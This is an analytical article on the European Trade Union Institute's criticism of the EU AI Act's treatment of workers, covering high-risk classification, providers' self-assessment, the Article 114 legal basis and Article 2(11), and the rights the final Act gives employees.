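# The European Trade Union Institute's critique of the EU AI Act and its call for a directive on AI at work

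## The 2021 AI Act proposal and the ETUI's response

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU's legislators adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets aims that each state must write into its national law. Within months of the proposal, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) argued that the planned regulation would not protect workers and that the EU needed a separate directive on AI in employment.

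### The institute and its author

The ETUI, in Brussels, is the research and training centre of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents trade unions at EU level and adopts political positions on their behalf. The institute took its present form in 2005, when three union bodies merged. OSE, a research centre on European social policy, describes it as independent but also as serving workers' interests. The ETUI's publications are best read as expert work written from the workers' side.

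The EU co-funds the institute, according to a notice in *Artificial intelligence, labour and society*, edited by Ponce Del Castillo (2024). The funding does not seem to have softened the institute's criticism. The notice also says that the views in the book are those of its authors and not necessarily those of the EU or the ETUI. This disclaimer matters more than usual because Aída Ponce Del Castillo, a senior researcher in the institute's Foresight Unit, wrote most of its work on the AI Act, so the critique attributed to the ETUI is largely hers.

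Ponce Del Castillo (2020) had asked for binding rules more than a year before the proposal, in a February foresight brief called *Labour in the age of AI*. She started from the fact that workers are subordinate to their employers, and warned that an EU eager to win a global race in AI might overlook their rights. Many of her examples concern algorithmic management, meaning the use of software, with or without AI, to assign, monitor or evaluate work or make other decisions about workers. Trackers followed Uber drivers and Deliveroo riders. According to a 2019 press report that she cites, Amazon ran a system that generated warnings and even dismissals over productivity without input from supervisors. She gives no figures on how common such systems were.

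Much of the 2020 brief argues for legislation on AI rather than voluntary commitments. About 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI already existed, but she found them too broad to help with workers' everyday problems. Codes of conduct carried no sanctions. Her example was the 2018 code against disinformation, which Google, Facebook and Twitter signed but, according to the Commission, failed to carry out properly. She accepted technical standards for technical questions but not for ethical ones, because a small number of mostly fee-paying members draft them outside the democratic process.

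In 2020, though, she did not ask for a new directive on AI. She wanted the EU to update laws it already had, on product safety, liability and data protection among others, and she named seven matters for them to cover:

- workers' privacy
- surveillance and tracking
- the purpose of algorithms
- a right to an explanation of automated decisions
- safety around robots
- the worker's final say when a machine provides input
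- "AI literacy", by which she meant a critical understanding of what AI does to one's job

One passage points towards the later call for a directive on AI at work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, has a single article on employment, Article 88, which lets member states make more specific rules on workers' data. Ponce Del Castillo recounts that this article was once meant to be a separate law, until the Commission decided against it.

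### What the Commission proposed

The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and received 1,215 contributions to the consultation that followed. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal sets out the options the Commission weighed, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the others. It argued that this would limit risks to safety and fundamental rights while minimising compliance costs and not slowing the uptake of AI.

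The Commission's proposal applied the EU's product-safety scheme to software. Under that scheme, a manufacturer must show that a product such as a machine or medical device meets certain requirements before selling it in the EU, and public authorities monitor the market afterwards. The Commission based the proposal mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows laws for the internal market, rather than Article 153, which allows minimum standards for working conditions.

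On its website, in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the Commission presented four levels of risk. (The memorandum has three, because it treats low and minimal risk as one.)

| Level of risk | Consequence under the proposal | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Ban | Social scoring by public authorities |
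| High | Set requirements and a check before sale or use | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring of workers |
| Limited | Duty to tell people about the system | Systems that converse with people, emotion recognition |
| Minimal | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct | Everything else |

Most of the proposal's binding rules concerned high-risk systems. Annex III of the proposal listed the high-risk uses, including some in employment. The listed systems had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. The check that a system meets these requirements is called a conformity assessment. For nearly all Annex III uses, the company behind the system would carry out this check alone, which the Commission called "internal control" and critics call self-assessment. Companies that followed harmonised standards, which are technical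 standards from the European standards bodies, would be presumed to comply with the law.

The proposal placed most duties on the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. It placed lighter duties on the "user", renamed the "deployer" in the final Act, who uses the system under their own authority. If a software company sells a retailer a program that ranks job applications, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the user. Job applicants ranked by the program are neither, nor are warehouse workers whose pace a system measures. In recital 36 of the proposal, the Commission wrote that employees and people who work through platforms should in principle not count as users.

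The proposed law had many rules about how companies should build and document AI systems, but few about the people those systems affected. For instance, the transparency rules for high-risk systems were meant to let the user understand the output, and in the ranking example the user is the retailer.

### The claims of the 2021 brief

Ponce Del Castillo responded with a nine-page policy brief, *The AI Regulation* (2021). Its full title includes the question of whether the EU was "entering an AI regulatory winter" and a demand for an "ad hoc directive", meaning one made specifically for AI in employment. Her argument rests on three claims in her summary of the policy issues.

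Ponce Del Castillo wrote that AI systems at work are intrusive and harm workers, and that the Commission had failed to address what is specific to employment, including platform work, which people get through apps such as Uber's. The proposal did cover employment in its high-risk list. Recital 36 mentions platform workers and explains that employment is high-risk because such systems can affect careers and livelihoods, perpetuate discrimination and intrude on privacy. The imbalance of power between the parties is also one of the criteria for adding further uses to the list. But the Commission included no rule built on the employment relationship itself, such as a duty on the employer to consult staff before switching a system on. Ponce Del Castillo made the point more precisely a year later in *Artificial intelligence*, written for Social Europe. She argued that employment fell outside the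 law's legal scope because the Commission had framed it as product safety, and that a place on the high-risk list gave workers no specific protection.

She also argued that by concentrating on high-risk applications, the Commission had left the majority of uses in the low-risk class, where nobody evaluates them and they are "de facto authorised". This is largely right. The Commission had considered mandatory requirements for all AI systems and rejected them, and outside the high-risk list it asked for little more than telling people, in certain cases, that they were dealing with AI. But "authorised" is an overstatement, because the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws continued to apply to every system, and an employer who broke them could not cite the AI Act as permission. Her claim is also about AI uses in general. How many *workplace* uses would avoid the high-risk requirements depends on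 the wording of Annex III.

Finally, she objected that providers could put high-risk systems on the market after meeting the requirements and completing an assessment based on their own internal checks. In her view this "stacks the deck in favour of tech providers", when the protection of citizens and workers should have come first. The Commission had defended internal checks on the grounds that the sector was young and expertise in auditing AI was still scarce. In its consultation, more than half of those who gave an opinion on enforcement favoured combining self-assessment beforehand with enforcement afterwards, and the Commission noted that this support came especially from business associations. Their support somewhat strengthens her argument that the design favoured providers, although it does not show that outside auditors would have been available in 2021.

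Ponce Del Castillo explained the phrase "regulatory winter" in her title at a webinar on 9 July 2021, which Brave New Europe reported in *Calls for new EU Directive to protect workers from AI*. The proposal, she said, "had high expectations, but was disappointing with many critical gaps". The phrase echoes "AI winter", researchers' name for periods when interest and funding dried up after AI had failed to live up to its promise. So her regulatory winter refers to a large EU law on AI that would fall short of what people had been led to hope for, rather than to an absence of regulation.

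She was sharper at the webinar than in the summary of the brief. She called labour rights "completely absent" from the proposal and said that the Commission had designed it to promote AI as an industrial sector. Taken literally, both remarks go too far. Recital 36 deals with work, and in its press release for the proposal, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the European Commission promised to guarantee people's safety and fundamental rights as well as to strengthen investment and innovation. The first remark holds up better if "labour rights" means rights that a worker or union could invoke against an employer. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford professor who specialises in labour law, said at the same event that he also found the proposal disappointing on workers' rights. He thought the GDPR had given workers some protection, but that the EU had dealt with algorithms in silos and the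 AI Act had missed the chance to bring in labour law.

### How other critics reacted

Others shared most of her diagnosis. The labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano had complained about self-assessment as early as April 2021 in *The EU proposed regulation on AI*, on the blog Global Workplace Law and Policy. He found it disappointing that workplace systems would get less protection than the high-risk systems that an outside body must examine, given how severe the consequences at work can be.

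The ETUC's first statement, *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), made the same complaint in its headline, that the Commission had failed to address the workplace dimension. The confederation wanted the law to treat any AI system in the workplace as high-risk, because applications that look harmless can damage privacy or health once an employer combines them with others. It asked for an authorised third party to assess employment systems, and for seats for trade unions in the governance of the planned European AI board. It also opposed the use of "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision, for workplace AI. On 7 June 2021, Isabelle Schömann, a confederal secretary, sent members of the European Parliament almost the same text in the ETUC's *European Trade Union Confederation Assessment of the AI regulation*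 (2021). She added that the demands, which the confederation had formulated the previous October, were still valid.

UNI Europa, the European federation of service workers' unions, went into more detail that same month. Its *Comments on the Commission proposal for a regulation* (2021) gives the clearest statement of the problem with the word "user", which in a work context means the employer or a manager, not the worker subject to the system. The federation overstated the matter by writing that the proposal did not mention workers at all, but it was right that the definitions left them out. Like the ETUC, it wanted all AI at work classed as high-risk and assessed independently. It put more emphasis on collective bargaining than the others did, and it feared that the EU regulation might override stronger national rules, such as Spain's new law on algorithmic transparency or the German system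 of co-decision between employers and staff.

The ETUC's statement overlaps heavily with Ponce Del Castillo's work. Like her, the ETUC distrusts standards bodies, appeals to the precautionary principle (acting on a serious risk before the evidence is complete) and uses the term "AI literacy". The overlap is hardly surprising because the ETUI is the ETUC's research centre, and it is difficult to tell who borrowed what from whom.

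In the spring and early summer of 2021, both union organisations wanted to amend the proposed AI Act, mainly through a longer high-risk list, outside assessors and a formal role for unions. UNI Europa also wanted the EU to revise its existing labour law. Neither was calling for a separate directive on AI at work, whereas Ponce Del Castillo made the need for one the main conclusion of her brief. The ETUC (2023) later backed the idea in a resolution that cited her work and called the Commission's proposal "more than disappointing" for workers.

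## Which workplace systems count as high-risk, and who checks them

The unions had asked for all AI at work to be classed as high-risk and checked by outside assessors. The legislators agreed to neither request. They widened the list of high-risk uses at work in one place, narrowed it in others, and let providers continue to assess their own systems. They also added an exemption that providers apply to their own products. Providers therefore decide more for themselves than they would have under the proposal Ponce Del Castillo criticised.

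### The employment entry in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Point 4 covers employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment. A system used by an employer is high-risk under this point only if its intended purpose matches one of the listed uses. De Stefano quoted the proposed wording on Global Workplace Law and Policy when it came out, and the legislators later changed it in several places.

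| Subject | Proposal, 2021 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruitment and selection | Covered, notably advertising vacancies, screening applications and evaluating candidates | Covered, but the wording on advertising now refers to "targeted" advertisements |
| Terms of work | Not mentioned | Decisions affecting them |
| Promotion and termination | Decisions on either | Decisions on either |
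| Task allocation | Any | Only if "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" |
| Performance and behaviour | Monitoring and evaluation | Monitoring and evaluation |

The line on terms of work helps workers because it adds software that sets pay or working time. Under the 2021 wording, pay-setting software would have been high-risk only if it also did something else on the list, such as evaluating workers. The new condition on task allocation weakens their protection, but how much depends on how authorities interpret "behaviour".

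The best guide to that is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing the guidelines, as Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported. It published the draft on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, it then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version does not appear to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

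The Commission reads point 4 broadly in the draft. It counts punctuality, response times and customer ratings as individual behaviour. It treats monitoring and evaluation as alternatives, so a system that only monitors workers' performance can be high-risk even if it has no effect on their pay or hours. It includes freelancers and platform workers. A manager's sign-off does not change the classification, and software can count as "making" a decision when a person formally takes it but relies heavily on the output, so suppliers cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding such a formal step.

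### The exemption for minor tasks

Under the 2021 proposal, every system with a purpose listed in Annex III was high-risk. During the negotiations the legislators added Article 6(3), often called the filter, which lets a provider exempt a listed system that does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
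- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

Meeting one of these conditions is enough. The provider does not have to show separately that the risk is small, although the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly.

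A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or movements. Much of the software that unions worry about does this. Sorting people by age or height without drawing any conclusion about them is not necessarily profiling.

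A provider that uses the exemption must write down what the system is for, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone, and must register the system in an EU database. After that, neither the provider nor the employer has any of the duties that come with a high-risk system. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment did not change these provisions. An authority can later overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

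### Two programs for a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse operator is choosing between two programs. One is ranking software that measures how fast each worker picks items, ranks the workers and gives the fastest the best shifts. The other is a rota tool that fills shifts using only the hours workers have said they can work.

The ranking software is high-risk under both versions of point 4. The 2021 version would have covered it as task allocation and as monitoring. The adopted version covers it because it evaluates performance and allocates work according to behaviour. The exemption does not apply, because ranking people by their performance is profiling. The European Commission gives a very similar example, which it classes as high-risk with no exemption. In that example, a scheduler at a retail or logistics company ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they turn down shifts.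 Workers near the bottom get less important and possibly fewer shifts, and lower variable pay.

The 2021 text referred to task allocation without any condition, so the rota tool would probably have been high-risk, provided that assigning a shift counts as allocating a task. Under the adopted text it is not, and the European Commission names availability "as indicated by workers in scheduling tools" as a neutral criterion that keeps a system off the list. The Act may not cover the tool at all. The Commission notes in the general part of the draft that an AI system has to infer its outputs from its inputs, and that not all automated decision-making software does so. A rota program that only applies fixed rules may well fall outside that definition.

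From 2 December 2027, the supplier of the ranking software will have to manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it. It will also need a quality management system, a conformity assessment, an entry in the EU database and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The supplier of the rota tool has none of these duties, though if the tool counts as AI, it must still support AI literacy among its own staff. It does not have to record why it thinks the tool is not high-risk, because that duty applies only to listed systems that use the exemption. A union official searching the database would therefore not find the rota tool.

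Small changes could turn the rota tool into a high-risk system. If a supplier sells a speed tracker and a rota tool as separate modules that work together, the European Commission treats them as one system. If the warehouse operator starts feeding speed data into the rota tool, and so changes the tool's purpose, the operator becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Commission is less clear about working time. It counts a significant change to someone's regular hours as a decision on the terms of work, which would make even an availability-based tool high-risk if it made such changes. But it also says that allocation by availability is outside the high-risk list, and it does not explain how the two positions fit together.

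### Do most workplace uses escape evaluation?

The rota tool is one of the uses that Ponce Del Castillo warned nobody would evaluate. But it is also the less worrying of the two programs, and the criticism is much weaker if most of the systems that escape evaluation are like it.

The employment part of the Commission's draft has 32 worked examples, apart from those in the running text. Of these, 14 are high-risk systems, 7 are on the high-risk list but exempt, and 11 are outside it. The Commission chose the examples to illustrate the rules, so their proportions may not reflect the market, and the kinds of system in each group are more informative.

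| High-risk | Listed but exempt | Outside the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking job applicants or scoring their answers | Confirming an applicant's professional accreditation | Flagging discriminatory wording in job advertisements |
| Background checks that produce a risk score | Scheduling interviews | Helping applicants tailor their own CVs |
| Assigning a law firm's cases by lawyers' billing hours and response times | Compiling attendance records for managers | Booking desks and meeting rooms |
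| Suspending online tutors whose scores fall | Polishing a manager's finished promotion report | Suggesting busy areas to couriers, with no penalty for ignoring them |
| Adjusting drivers' pay by ratings and speed | Auditing past hiring on anonymised data | Giving feedback on voluntary training to the employee alone |

Nearly all the systems in the left-hand column score or rank people, while almost none in the other two columns do so for an employer. On this reading, the systems with the most power over someone's job are evaluated, but only by the companies that make them.

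Lawyers who advise employers seem to read the draft the same way. In *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker tells businesses to presume that any tool that scores, ranks or prioritises people is high-risk unless they can document a narrow procedural purpose. It also advises them to remove acceptance rates and ratings from task-allocation tools where they can. If companies follow this advice, some ranking software will become more like the rota tool, and workers will benefit even though nobody has to assess the result.

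The charge is stronger for surveillance that employers justify on other grounds. The European Commission excludes from point 4 any system that an employer uses purely for medical or safety reasons, to protect property, or to meet an outside legal duty such as logging financial transactions. A camera system that monitors for theft may watch warehouse workers as closely as one that measures their speed, but it stays outside point 4 as long as nobody also uses it to judge their performance. The supplier defines the system's purpose and makes that classification before the system is installed. The Commission says that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to keep a system out of the high-risk category when the company's marketing promotes a high-risk use. Authorities can challenge a misleading classification, but someone has to notice the discrepancy first.

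### How a provider assesses its own system

Annex VI of the Act sets out three steps for internal control:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the requirements in Article 17.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

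The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. In the warehouse example, the company that built the ranking software would decide whether its speed measure treats older or disabled workers unfairly, and whether a supervisor can realistically override the ranking. No outsider has to see the file unless an authority asks for it. Under the 2026 amendment, smaller companies can also file simplified technical documentation, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. That may matter for recruitment and rota software if many of its suppliers are small.

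A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, must check some biometric systems if harmonised standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them. A provider that has fully applied them may choose internal control instead. Employment systems always go through internal control, so even when standards are missing, a company selling software that ranks workers interprets the legal requirements alone.

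On Global Workplace Law and Policy, De Stefano objected to this difference in treatment and also complained that the Commission had not put the self-assessment rule through any EU-level dialogue between employers and unions. De Stefano's other complaint was that the Commission had dropped a protection from the leaked draft, which let the people overseeing a system decide not to use its output without fearing negative consequences. This seems to me the more important complaint for daily working life, because a supervisor who risks a reprimand for overriding a system's ranking is unlikely to be an effective check on it.

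The case for self-assessment rests on cost, the shortage of assessors and the authorities' power to step in later. The shortage was real and has lasted. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes part of the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to member states' delay in setting up conformity assessment frameworks. If the legislators had accepted the ETUC's demand for third-party assessment, suppliers of recruitment and scheduling software would have had to wait for assessors who in many cases did not yet exist.

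The argument from later supervision is weaker so far. The law gives authorities strong powers to demand a provider's documents, reclassify its system, order corrections and impose fines. But according to Digital Watch, several member states had not yet designated these authorities in early 2026. Working authorities matter more under internal checks than under outside audits, because without them nobody independent examines the product.

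Under Article 43(6) of the Act, the Commission can move employment systems from self-assessment to assessment by notified bodies without a new law, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether enough assessors are available. The shortage of assessors therefore justifies self-assessment only temporarily. From the unions' point of view, outside assessment would still be limited, because the assessor would check whether the ranking software meets the Act's requirements, not whether an employer should rank warehouse workers by speed at all.

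### Harmonised standards and the unions' part in them

The Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must be suitably accurate and its remaining risks must be acceptable, but the legislators did not say how accurate, or acceptable to whom. They left much of the detail to harmonised standards. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers, but only if the standard's reference is in the EU's Official Journal. For the system itself, the European Commission asked the standards bodies to cover the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Standards are voluntary, but the presumption makes them attractive, especially to a company that assesses itself.

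The standards are also very late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, when that timeline was last updated, one harmonised standard was out and the rest were still in development.

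EN 18286 is a standard on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers how a provider organises its own work and is not specific to any sector. A supplier of ranking software can use it to set up procedures for testing and record-keeping, but it does not describe what a fair ranking of warehouse workers would look like.

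Trade unions take part in standard-setting but have no vote, and the national standards bodies make the decisions. Natalia Giorgi's chapter in the ETUI's 2024 book discusses this position. In June 2025 the ETUC's task force on AI standards met to review the drafts on risk management and quality management, and sent comments to the responsible committee, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Both drafts drew many comments from various sides. The committee was still working through them when CEN-CENELEC published its account, so it is hard to judge how much the ETUC achieved.

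The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is. The Commission replied that it reviews each finished standard before publishing the reference. This review can catch a standard that falls short of the law, but by then the unions have largely lost their chance to influence the text.

The risk-management standard will probably matter more to workers than EN 18286 does. In 2020, Ponce Del Castillo accepted standards for technical questions but not for ethical ones, and risk management involves both. How to measure a program's error rate is a technical question, but whether to accept the remaining risk that it will wrongly take shifts away from someone is an ethical one. Under internal control, the supplier decides whether that risk is acceptable, with guidance from a committee in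 which the workers' representatives cannot vote.

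## The internal-market legal basis and what the final Act gives workers

In several member states, workers' representatives have more power over monitoring software than they have in the standards committees. Employers there must involve them or a public body before introducing the software, and in some countries the representatives can veto it. Labour lawyers and the ETUC feared that the AI Act would override these national rules. If it had, some workers would have been worse off than without the Act.

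### The case against Article 114

De Stefano raised the problem on Global Workplace Law and Policy in April 2021. With Antonio Aloisi, a labour law professor in Madrid, De Stefano developed it that November in *Artificial intelligence and workers' rights* (2021), written for Social Europe. The ETUC took it up in the resolution that its executive committee adopted in December 2022. Put together, the argument has four steps:

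1. The proposal's main legal basis, Article 114 TFEU, serves free movement in the internal market. De Stefano and Aloisi call this a "liberalising legal basis". The ETUC goes further, arguing that Article 114 excludes the regulation of workers' rights and interests "by definition".
2. The proposal covered the use of AI systems as well as their sale. The ETUC would have accepted a simple product-safety law in principle. But it quotes recital 1 of the proposal, which aimed to stop member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".
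3. Rules on works councils and monitoring restrict the use of AI. De Stefano and Aloisi feared that courts might find them excessive next to the regulation's own safeguards, and therefore an obstacle to trade in AI services. The ETUC had the same fear about national health and safety rules.
4. EU law prevails over national law that conflicts with it. The regulation would then act as a "ceiling" on labour protection rather than a "floor", as De Stefano put it.

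In the warehouse example, the operator could have installed the ranking software over the works council's objection, on the grounds that the product met the EU's requirements.

Article 114 does not appear in the summary of Ponce Del Castillo's 2021 brief. She mainly objected that the product-safety approach would do too little for workers, while De Stefano, Aloisi and the ETUC worried that it would take away protection workers already had.

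The Treaty excludes provisions "relating to the rights and interests of employed persons" from Article 114, which helps explain why the Commission put no consultation rights into the proposal. But this creates a tension in the ETUC's reasoning, because the exclusion is also a reason to doubt that a law based on Article 114 could abolish such rights. De Stefano and Aloisi gave another reason for doubt. The Commission had promised that the AI Act would leave the GDPR intact, including Article 88, which permits national rules on workers' data. They therefore saw a risk that the Act might be interpreted as a ceiling, and asked for an explicit clause to rule that out.

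Legal scholars disagree about what Article 114 is for. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* presents the article as a basis for a regulated market that includes the protection of fundamental rights, so an internal-market law need not be bad for workers. But a law can protect rights and still displace stronger national ones. *Legal imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that this displacement is probably the Act's main effect, because the Act pre-empts national rules on almost all AI systems but places substantive duties on only a fraction of them. On this reading, the critics of 2021 were right that an internal-market law could displace national protections, but whether this happened in the workplace depended on the Act's exceptions.

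### Article 2(11) and its limits

The legislators added such an exception. Article 2(11) lets the EU and the member states keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers' rights when employers use AI. They may also encourage or allow collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. This is close to the clause De Stefano and Aloisi had requested. *Recital 1* of the adopted text, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still describes the Act as a uniform framework for the internal market and still bars national restrictions that the Act does not explicitly authorise. Article 2(11) provides that authorisation for employment.

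The final Act largely settles the dispute over whether it sets a maximum or a minimum level of protection for workers, because member states can keep or adopt rules that are more favourable to them. German works councils keep their rights over monitoring technology, and Spain keeps its law on algorithmic transparency. A member state could even forbid employers to rank warehouse workers by speed.

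Article 2(11) allows countries to have strong rules, but it gives workers no new right, so those in countries with weak rules gain nothing from it. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025), a guide from the digital-rights group CDT Europe, points out that whether workers can veto an AI system still depends on national law and collective agreements.

The clause also concerns employers' use of AI, not the design or sale of AI products. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) argues that the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers of high-risk systems. If so, a state may require the warehouse operator to obtain the works council's consent, but it probably may not require the software company to hire an outside assessor before selling the product. The unions' demand for independent assessment is therefore hard to meet at national level.

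### Bans and human oversight

The clearest gain for workers is Article 5's ban on AI that infers emotions in the workplace, in force since February 2025. The ETUC had given the example of call-centre software that judges agents by the mood it detects in their conversations. The ban covers such software if it analyses the agent's voice but not if it analyses written chats, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, meaning data on physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face or voice.

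The ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for medical and safety reasons. In *The AI Act*, written for Social Europe shortly after the political agreement on the Act in December 2023, Ponce Del Castillo asked where safety begins and ends, and whether workers would have a say. The Commission has since answered part of her question in guidelines that Lazaro Cabrera and Maier summarise. Employers may not use the medical exception to monitor stress, nor the safety exception to prevent theft. The ban also protects job applicants, but the Commission allows emotion recognition in training if the results do not reach the personnel department or affect the worker's career. The Act does not treat pain and fatigue as emotions, so a camera that checks whether a forklift driver is falling asleep remains legal.

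Article 5 also prohibits systems that use biometric data to deduce trade union membership. The ETUC had wanted to ban any software that predicts membership. The prohibition does not cover software that predicts it from emails or contacts, though the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The Act bans real-time biometric identification only for law enforcement, with exceptions, so any limits on employers' use of it come from the GDPR and national law.

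Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, and Article 26 requires employers who use these systems to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the warehouse, a supervisor must be able to overrule the ranking. The ETUC also wanted legal protection for supervisors who do so, and the legislators did not restore the wording whose removal De Stefano had criticised.

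The Swedish union lawyer Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam writes in OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) that it is still unclear what effective oversight requires in practice. Courts have said more about human involvement under the GDPR, and for now a dismissed worker has more to gain from two of their 2023 rulings than from the AI Act. The EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated even when a person takes part, if that person has no real influence on the outcome. An Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of driver deactivations was merely symbolic.

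### Information, consultation and agreement

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Of the Act's provisions, this one most directly addresses the complaint that the Act ignored the employment relationship, but informing workers is the weakest of three ways to involve them.

| Form of involvement | What the employer must do | Where the duty comes from for the ranking software |
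| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Tell workers and their representatives beforehand | Article 26(7) of the AI Act |
| Consultation | Hear the representatives' views, but remain free to go ahead | Older EU directives, if they cover the case, and national law |
| Agreement | Obtain consent or do without the system | National law or a collective agreement |

Lazaro Cabrera and Maier describe the EU rules on consultation as a patchwork. A 1989 directive on health and safety requires consultation on new technologies, but only about their consequences for safety and health. A 2002 directive requires larger employers to consult staff on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, but it is unclear whether introducing AI counts. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 removes this doubt for platforms by stating that the 2002 duty includes decisions to introduce automated monitoring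 or decision-making. Warehouse workers' representatives may therefore have to argue for consultation that food couriers' representatives can insist on.

The notice can be brief, since the employer only has to tell workers that they will be subject to the system. The ETUC wanted employers to give a full account of the data the system uses, who has access to that data and how jobs will change, and to pay for outside experts. Without some of this, workers' representatives may be unable to judge a ranking system even if they know it is coming.

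### Impact assessments and explanations

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. It applies to public bodies, to private bodies that provide public services, and to certain uses in banking and insurance. A public hospital that uses such a system to rank nurses must carry out an assessment, but the warehouse operator need not. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier call these assessments perhaps the most positive aspect of the Act, but regret that they do not cover most private employers. Public bodies must publish a summary of the results in the EU database, but need not give their staff the full results. Gill-Pedro reads Article 27 as a minimum that national authorities may exceed.

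Article 86 gives workers a right to an explanation when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them. The worker can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right also applies when a manager uses the output to make the decision, while the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made with little or no human involvement.

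In her earlier article for Social Europe, Ponce Del Castillo wanted workers to receive an explanation they could act on and to be able to challenge the decision before the employer or a court. Article 86 gives them an explanation but no right to challenge the decision. A picker who learns that a faulty scanner lowered her score must rely on other laws to get her shifts back. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier add that many employers will not understand the system well enough to explain it.

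Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, even if the breach does not affect them. This helps unions, which can complain without exposing an individual worker. However, the authority has no duty to investigate or reply.

### How the ETUI's judgement developed

Ponce Del Castillo first assessed the agreed text in December 2023, when she called it "a deregulatory regulation" in *The AI Act*. Her main evidence was a remark by Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, that the Act was a "launch pad" for EU start-ups. She also listed loopholes, including the new filter for high-risk systems, the exceptions to impact assessments and the lower caps on fines for small firms. She predicted that the lower caps would tempt large companies to hand their riskiest projects to start-ups, but she gave no example.

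*Legal imaginations of the AI Act* uses "deregulatory" to mean that the Act displaces national law. The word fits better in that sense than in its usual one, since the Act created duties where there had been none. In employment, however, Article 2(11) limits this displacement.

By June 2024 she was writing for people who had to work with the Act. In *The EU's AI Act* (2024) she identified five openings for workers and their representatives:

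- taking part in risk assessments
- contributing to harmonised standards, though without a vote
- training and AI literacy
- a role in human oversight
- helping to write voluntary codes of conduct

These are opportunities more than rights. The employer has to inform workers and organise oversight, but does not have to let them take part in either the risk assessment or the oversight. She was most hopeful about Article 2(11), the clause that answered the ceiling argument. She called it "forward-looking" because it left room for an EU instrument dedicated to AI at work, and it became part of her case for further legislation.

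Ponce Del Castillo and Taes make the same criticism in a 2025 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law*. They write that the Act gives workers no specific rights and that the legislators could have added another legal basis to address social issues. The first claim is too strong, since Article 26(7) creates a duty owed specifically to workers. After describing Article 2(11), they also warn that neglect of labour issues "may in fact diminish" the protection of labour law. They cite Ponce Del Castillo's 2021 brief, De Stefano and Adams-Prassl, all of which predate that clause, and do not explain why the risk would remain despite it.

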